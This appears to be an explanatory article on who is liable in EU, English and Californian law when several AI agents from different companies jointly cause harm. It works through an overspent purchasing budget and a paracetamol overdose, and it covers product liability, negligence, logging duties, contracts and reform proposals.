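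An owner's accountability should also match what they control. The head of purchasing can answer for whether a ledger exists and covers every order, but not for a hidden fault in B's model. If the head of purchasing asks for a ledger and an executive refuses to pay for it, the audit trail should record the request and the refusal, so that the executive has to explain the overspend.

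## Who is liable in law

The firm can choose which employee answers for its budget, but the law determines who owes compensation to outsiders. A claimant without a contract usually has to show that the defendant broke a duty of care or sold a defective product. Passed checks are evidence on both points, but a court can still find that the checks were inadequate. An agent cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. According to the Solicitors Journal, no court has yet decided a case directly on point, although judges have so far looked past the software to the people and companies behind it.

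### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

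The purchasing firm cannot claim under the directive, which protects only natural persons. The directive also does not cover an overspend, because it is limited to death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of non-professional data.

In a consumer case, a company might sell a health assistant whose orchestrator consults two agents from other developers, one for pain and one for colds. An adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. The pain agent recommends 3 grams a day, and the cold agent recommends a remedy whose daily dose contains another 3. Each recommendation passes a check against the 4-gram limit. A user follows both, takes 6 grams a day and suffers liver damage.

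The directive treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The two agents are components, because the definition includes intangible items that are part of a product or connected to it. The seller is the manufacturer of the whole assistant. It is also liable for any defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate.

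A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones, so a developer cannot show that an agent is safe by testing it only in isolation. People can reasonably expect a health assistant to add up the doses it recommends, so this one is probably defective even though each agent kept to its limit. The user does not have to prove which agent went wrong.

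The agents' developers have a better defence. A component maker is liable only if its own component was defective and made the whole product defective. It is also not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The cold agent's developer could use this defence if the seller had told it to make the agent check only the remedy that the agent recommends.

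The directive also makes such claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

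However, a court can order disclosure only of evidence that the defendant has. A company that never logged its agents' handoffs may therefore avoid the presumption that follows from withholding evidence. The claimant would then have to argue that the missing record makes proof excessively difficult.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are *jointly and severally* liable, so the user can demand the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A third party's part in the harm does not reduce what the user receives, but the user's own fault may, for example if they ignored a clear warning on the packet.

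### Logs and supply chains under the AI Act

Logs required by the EU's AI Act could provide some of the missing evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the appliedAI Institute notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

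These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the supply-chain duties.

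The purchasing system would probably remain outside these rules, because ordinary purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even a high-risk system may log too little, because Article 12 does not mention handoffs between agents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and oversight.

Six months is also short compared with the time limits for claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company that may be liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A provider that keeps logs for the minimum period may delete them before the injured person knows whom to sue. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, but does not specify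 the length.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 25*, a firm also becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a firm that turned a general-purpose assistant into a tool for screening job applicants could take on a provider's duties.

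A written agreement is possible only if the parties know each other. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. When an orchestrator picks another company's agent mid-run, there may be no agreement unless a marketplace has imposed one on all its members.

### Negligence in England

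The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a statement in July 2026 on how the private law of England and Wales applies to AI harms. The statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to consider it. The UKJT concludes that existing law can deal with these harms, mainly through contract and negligence.

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and foreseeable loss that the breach caused. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. However, A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the UKJT also warns that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

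The statement also covers the doctrine of *material contribution to damage*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this doctrine applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A court can then hold a party liable because it materially contributed. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why the doctrine should not apply to AI.

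*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. If neither discharge alone would have crossed the threshold, the but-for test already identifies both plants as causes, as it does with two orders of 6. The doctrine is needed once a third plant discharges the same amount, because any two discharges are then enough to cross the threshold.

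The example also assumes that both plants were negligent. If each had released an amount that a careful operator would consider harmless, neither would have breached a duty, and the doctrine would not help the people downstream, because it relaxes the proof of causation but still requires proof of breach. Nor would it help people harmed by a collective error if every developer and deployer had taken reasonable care.

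Other English rules fill this gap only in part. Courts have accepted a material increase in risk as enough when science could not show which exposure to asbestos had caused an illness. But that rule still requires a breach, and A&O Shearman note that courts have not applied it outside personal injury. A hospital cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming the developer of a diagnostic tool, even if the hospital took care. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say that such duties are rare and make an organisation answer for its contractor's negligence, so such duties may not help if the contractor was careful too.

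Strict liability for products is also narrow. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely to cover pure software, although the Law Commission plans to review this. Where nobody was at fault and no strict liability rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

### Whether failing to test the combination is a breach

A claimant who finds no fault in any agent can still challenge the decision to use the agents together without a joint test. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT thinks professionals may be negligent if they fail to make sure that an AI system has been tested enough for its intended task.

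Testing one agent alone does not cover the task of spending from a budget that another agent also uses. The firm's record of individual validations would therefore support the claimant, because it would show that the firm had tested each part but never the combination. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, expects industry guidance to help courts decide what reasonable care requires. Reid and colleagues' advice to test all the agents together before using them could become part of that guidance. No court has yet confirmed this argument, but it follows from the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

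A negligence claim works best against whoever could have run the test, which in the purchasing case was only the firm. Database engineers have understood this kind of error since at least the 1990s, so the firm could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable. The claim is weaker if the harm came from a rare interaction among fifty agents. Mandagere notes that negligence claims may not succeed when a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

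If a defendant's breach of duty has made the claimant's case harder to prove, an English court may judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the example of a developer that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. This approach may protect claimants better than the EU rule on disclosure, because it can apply to logs that were never kept. Experts can also run experiments to fill gaps in the evidence, for example by giving the agents different inputs and comparing the results.

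### Agents chosen at run time in the United States

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability and point to the fault of others. The bill may have changed the law little. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters wrote that it only clarifies "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

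Srinivasan argues in a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that such rules assume one agent with a known developer and a person who authorised it to act. If a coordinating agent from one company picks an agent from a second, which calls an agent from a third, no person has chosen the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

Srinivasan sees a problem for the *component parts doctrine*, under which the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product. Courts normally know who assembled the product and from which parts, but here an agent assembled it during the run from parts that the agent's developer never specified. The rule that employers answer for their employees faces a similar problem, because it requires someone to have authorised the agent's actions.

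Rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in principle, but Srinivasan argues that claimants would need a record of the exchanges between the agents to show what each developer contributed. Most systems do not keep such a record. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence.

That last objection is weak, because the section applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. The difficulty comes later, when each company argues that the other two were at fault. AB 316 also does little about collective errors, because A's provider does not need to plead that A acted autonomously when it can show that A followed the firm's instructions.

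The argument about assembly is stronger, but a court could answer it by treating the way an orchestrator selects other agents as part of its design. A developer that lets its product call any agent on a marketplace has made a design choice, even if it did not choose the particular agent. The EU directive offers a similar route to liability, since a manufacturer is liable for components whose integration it authorised or consented to. Whether general permission to call other agents counts as consent is an open question.

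Others think existing law can settle much of the question of liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the lawyer Ryan Clarkson points to consumer-protection and product-liability law. Anat Lior of Drexel University adds that courts do not always have to understand how an AI system reached its decision. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault from that alone. The law professor Ryan Calo is more cautious. He expects courts to require proof of negligence in testing, release or monitoring, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

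Lior's inference works well when one company sold the whole system, as with the health assistant. It works less well when agents from unrelated companies first interact during a run, because the harm alone does not show which company was careless. Current law therefore seems adequate when there are good records and it is clear who assembled the system. Srinivasan's argument is strongest when both conditions are missing.

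### What contracts can settle

Between companies, contracts usually matter more than any of these rules. The parties can promise a certain quality in a warranty, agree to cover each other's losses in an indemnity, or cap what either owes.

An ordinary warranty, like a check on a single agent, can be met even when the joint result is wrong. If B's provider promises that B will never place an order above 10, an order for 6 keeps that promise no matter how much A has spent. The firm therefore needs terms that cover the joint result. For example, B's provider could promise that B will reserve money in the ledger before every order and that the firm will receive the handoff records after a failure. The contract could also specify how to divide any loss that occurs even though every agent met its specification.

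A&O Shearman describe a "squeezed middle" of companies that cannot pass on the risks they accept. Suppose an application developer is liable to its customer for up to £100,000, but its model supplier caps its own liability at £10,000. If the model causes the customer a loss of £100,000, the developer bears £90,000 of it.

Contracts between the companies also do little for outsiders. The user of the health assistant never agreed to the terms between its seller and the two developers. Under the EU directive, even a contract with the user cannot limit the manufacturer's liability for the injury. The companies can still divide the cost among themselves, and under the directive a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small software supplier.

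### Proposals for reform

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, recording the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. A common identity standard would let courts connect each agent to a company. These records would help under any liability rule, but the proposed fields omit the data an agent reads before acting. In the purchasing case, they would include O's instructions and both orders but not the budget figure each agent had read, so a court could not tell whether B had ignored A's order.

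Srinivasan also wants legislators to decide how companies share liability when their agents combine without direct human authorisation, and lists three options. Suppose a victim loses €90,000 and three companies are equally at fault. One is bankrupt, and the orchestrator's developer is one of the two that can pay.

| Rule | What the victim can collect | Who bears the bankrupt company's €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
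| Joint and several liability | €90,000 | The two solvent companies |
| Proportional shares | €60,000 | The victim |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | €90,000, unless the developer rebuts it | The orchestrator's developer, unless it can recover part from the other solvent company |

Proportional shares protect a company that contributed little from paying the others' shares. But the victim has to wait for the court to calculate the shares, which depend on disputed choices such as whom to count as a participant. The victim also bears the risk that one of the companies cannot pay.

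The presumption gives the victim a single company to sue, often the one best placed to enforce a limit on the total. It can also fall on the wrong company. If the purchasing firm had bought O from a software vendor and never specified in O's instructions that the budget was shared, the vendor would have to prove that the mistake was the firm's. Agents that interact on an open network may have no orchestrator, in which case the presumption would apply to nobody.

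An injured outsider is probably best served if the companies are jointly and severally liable to the victim and then share the liability proportionally among themselves. The companies can argue about their shares without delaying compensation, and they usually have better access to the records than the victim does. The EU directive already works roughly this way, though it leaves the division among companies to national law.

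None of these options compensates a victim if the law requires fault and everyone took care, but strict liability would. The Solicitors Journal reports that a discussion paper published in May 2026 by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, considered strict liability by analogy with dangerous activities. Supporters value certainty and compensation for victims, while critics fear that it would discourage useful agents and treat careful companies like careless ones. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026), the paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

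### The overspent budget

Suppose the purchasing firm is in England and its contracts with the providers promise only that A and B will obey the limits in their instructions. It will probably bear the whole loss:

1. The firm owes both suppliers the full price, 12 in total. It authorised the agents to buy, and the suppliers had no reason to know about its budget.
2. Its loss is at most the 2 above the budget. If it can use or resell the goods, the loss may be smaller or zero.
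3. It has no contract claim against the providers, because both agents obeyed their instructions.
4. A negligence claim would probably fail as well. English law rarely allows such claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant assumed responsibility for it, and neither provider knew that another agent was using the budget.
5. Material contribution does not help, because neither provider broke a duty. The only likely breach is the firm's own failure to test A and B together or to add a ledger.

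If B's provider had promised in the contract that B would coordinate its spending with other agents, the firm could claim the loss from that provider, up to any liability cap. If a vendor had sold O with a promise to enforce the total, the firm could claim from the vendor instead.

### The injured user

Suppose the health assistant first reaches the EU market in January 2027, and the user's injury causes losses of €90,000, mostly lost earnings. The user sues the seller under the national law that implements the directive and asks for the logs, which show that the orchestrator passed on both recommendations without adding up the doses. The court will probably find the assistant defective and presume that the overdose caused the liver damage.

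Adding 3 and 3 would have revealed the defect, so the defence that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time would fail. The seller therefore owes the full €90,000, unless the court reduces the amount because the user ignored a warning. The seller can seek a contribution from the agents' developers only if they are liable too, for example because an agent should have asked what other medicines the user was taking.

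In England, the user would probably have to prove negligence, because the assistant is pure software. That should be possible here, since the danger of taking two remedies with the same ingredient is well known and the seller chose to combine the agents. Either recommendation alone would have been safe, so each was a but-for cause of the harm and the user does not need the doctrine of material contribution. If a developer was also negligent, the seller can claim a contribution from that developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

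In California, the seller could not argue in its defense that its assistant had acted autonomously. It could still blame the two developers. If Calo is right, the user would have to show that the seller had been negligent, for instance in its testing.

The case is harder if the user installed the pain agent and the cold agent as separate apps, because no company combined them. Under the EU directive, the user must show that at least one app was itself defective. People often take a painkiller and a cold remedy together, so each developer should have expected the combination. Both apps are probably defective, and the user can claim the full €90,000 from either developer. If the harm had instead come from an interaction that neither developer could reasonably have foreseen, a court might find neither app defective, and the user would bear the loss.
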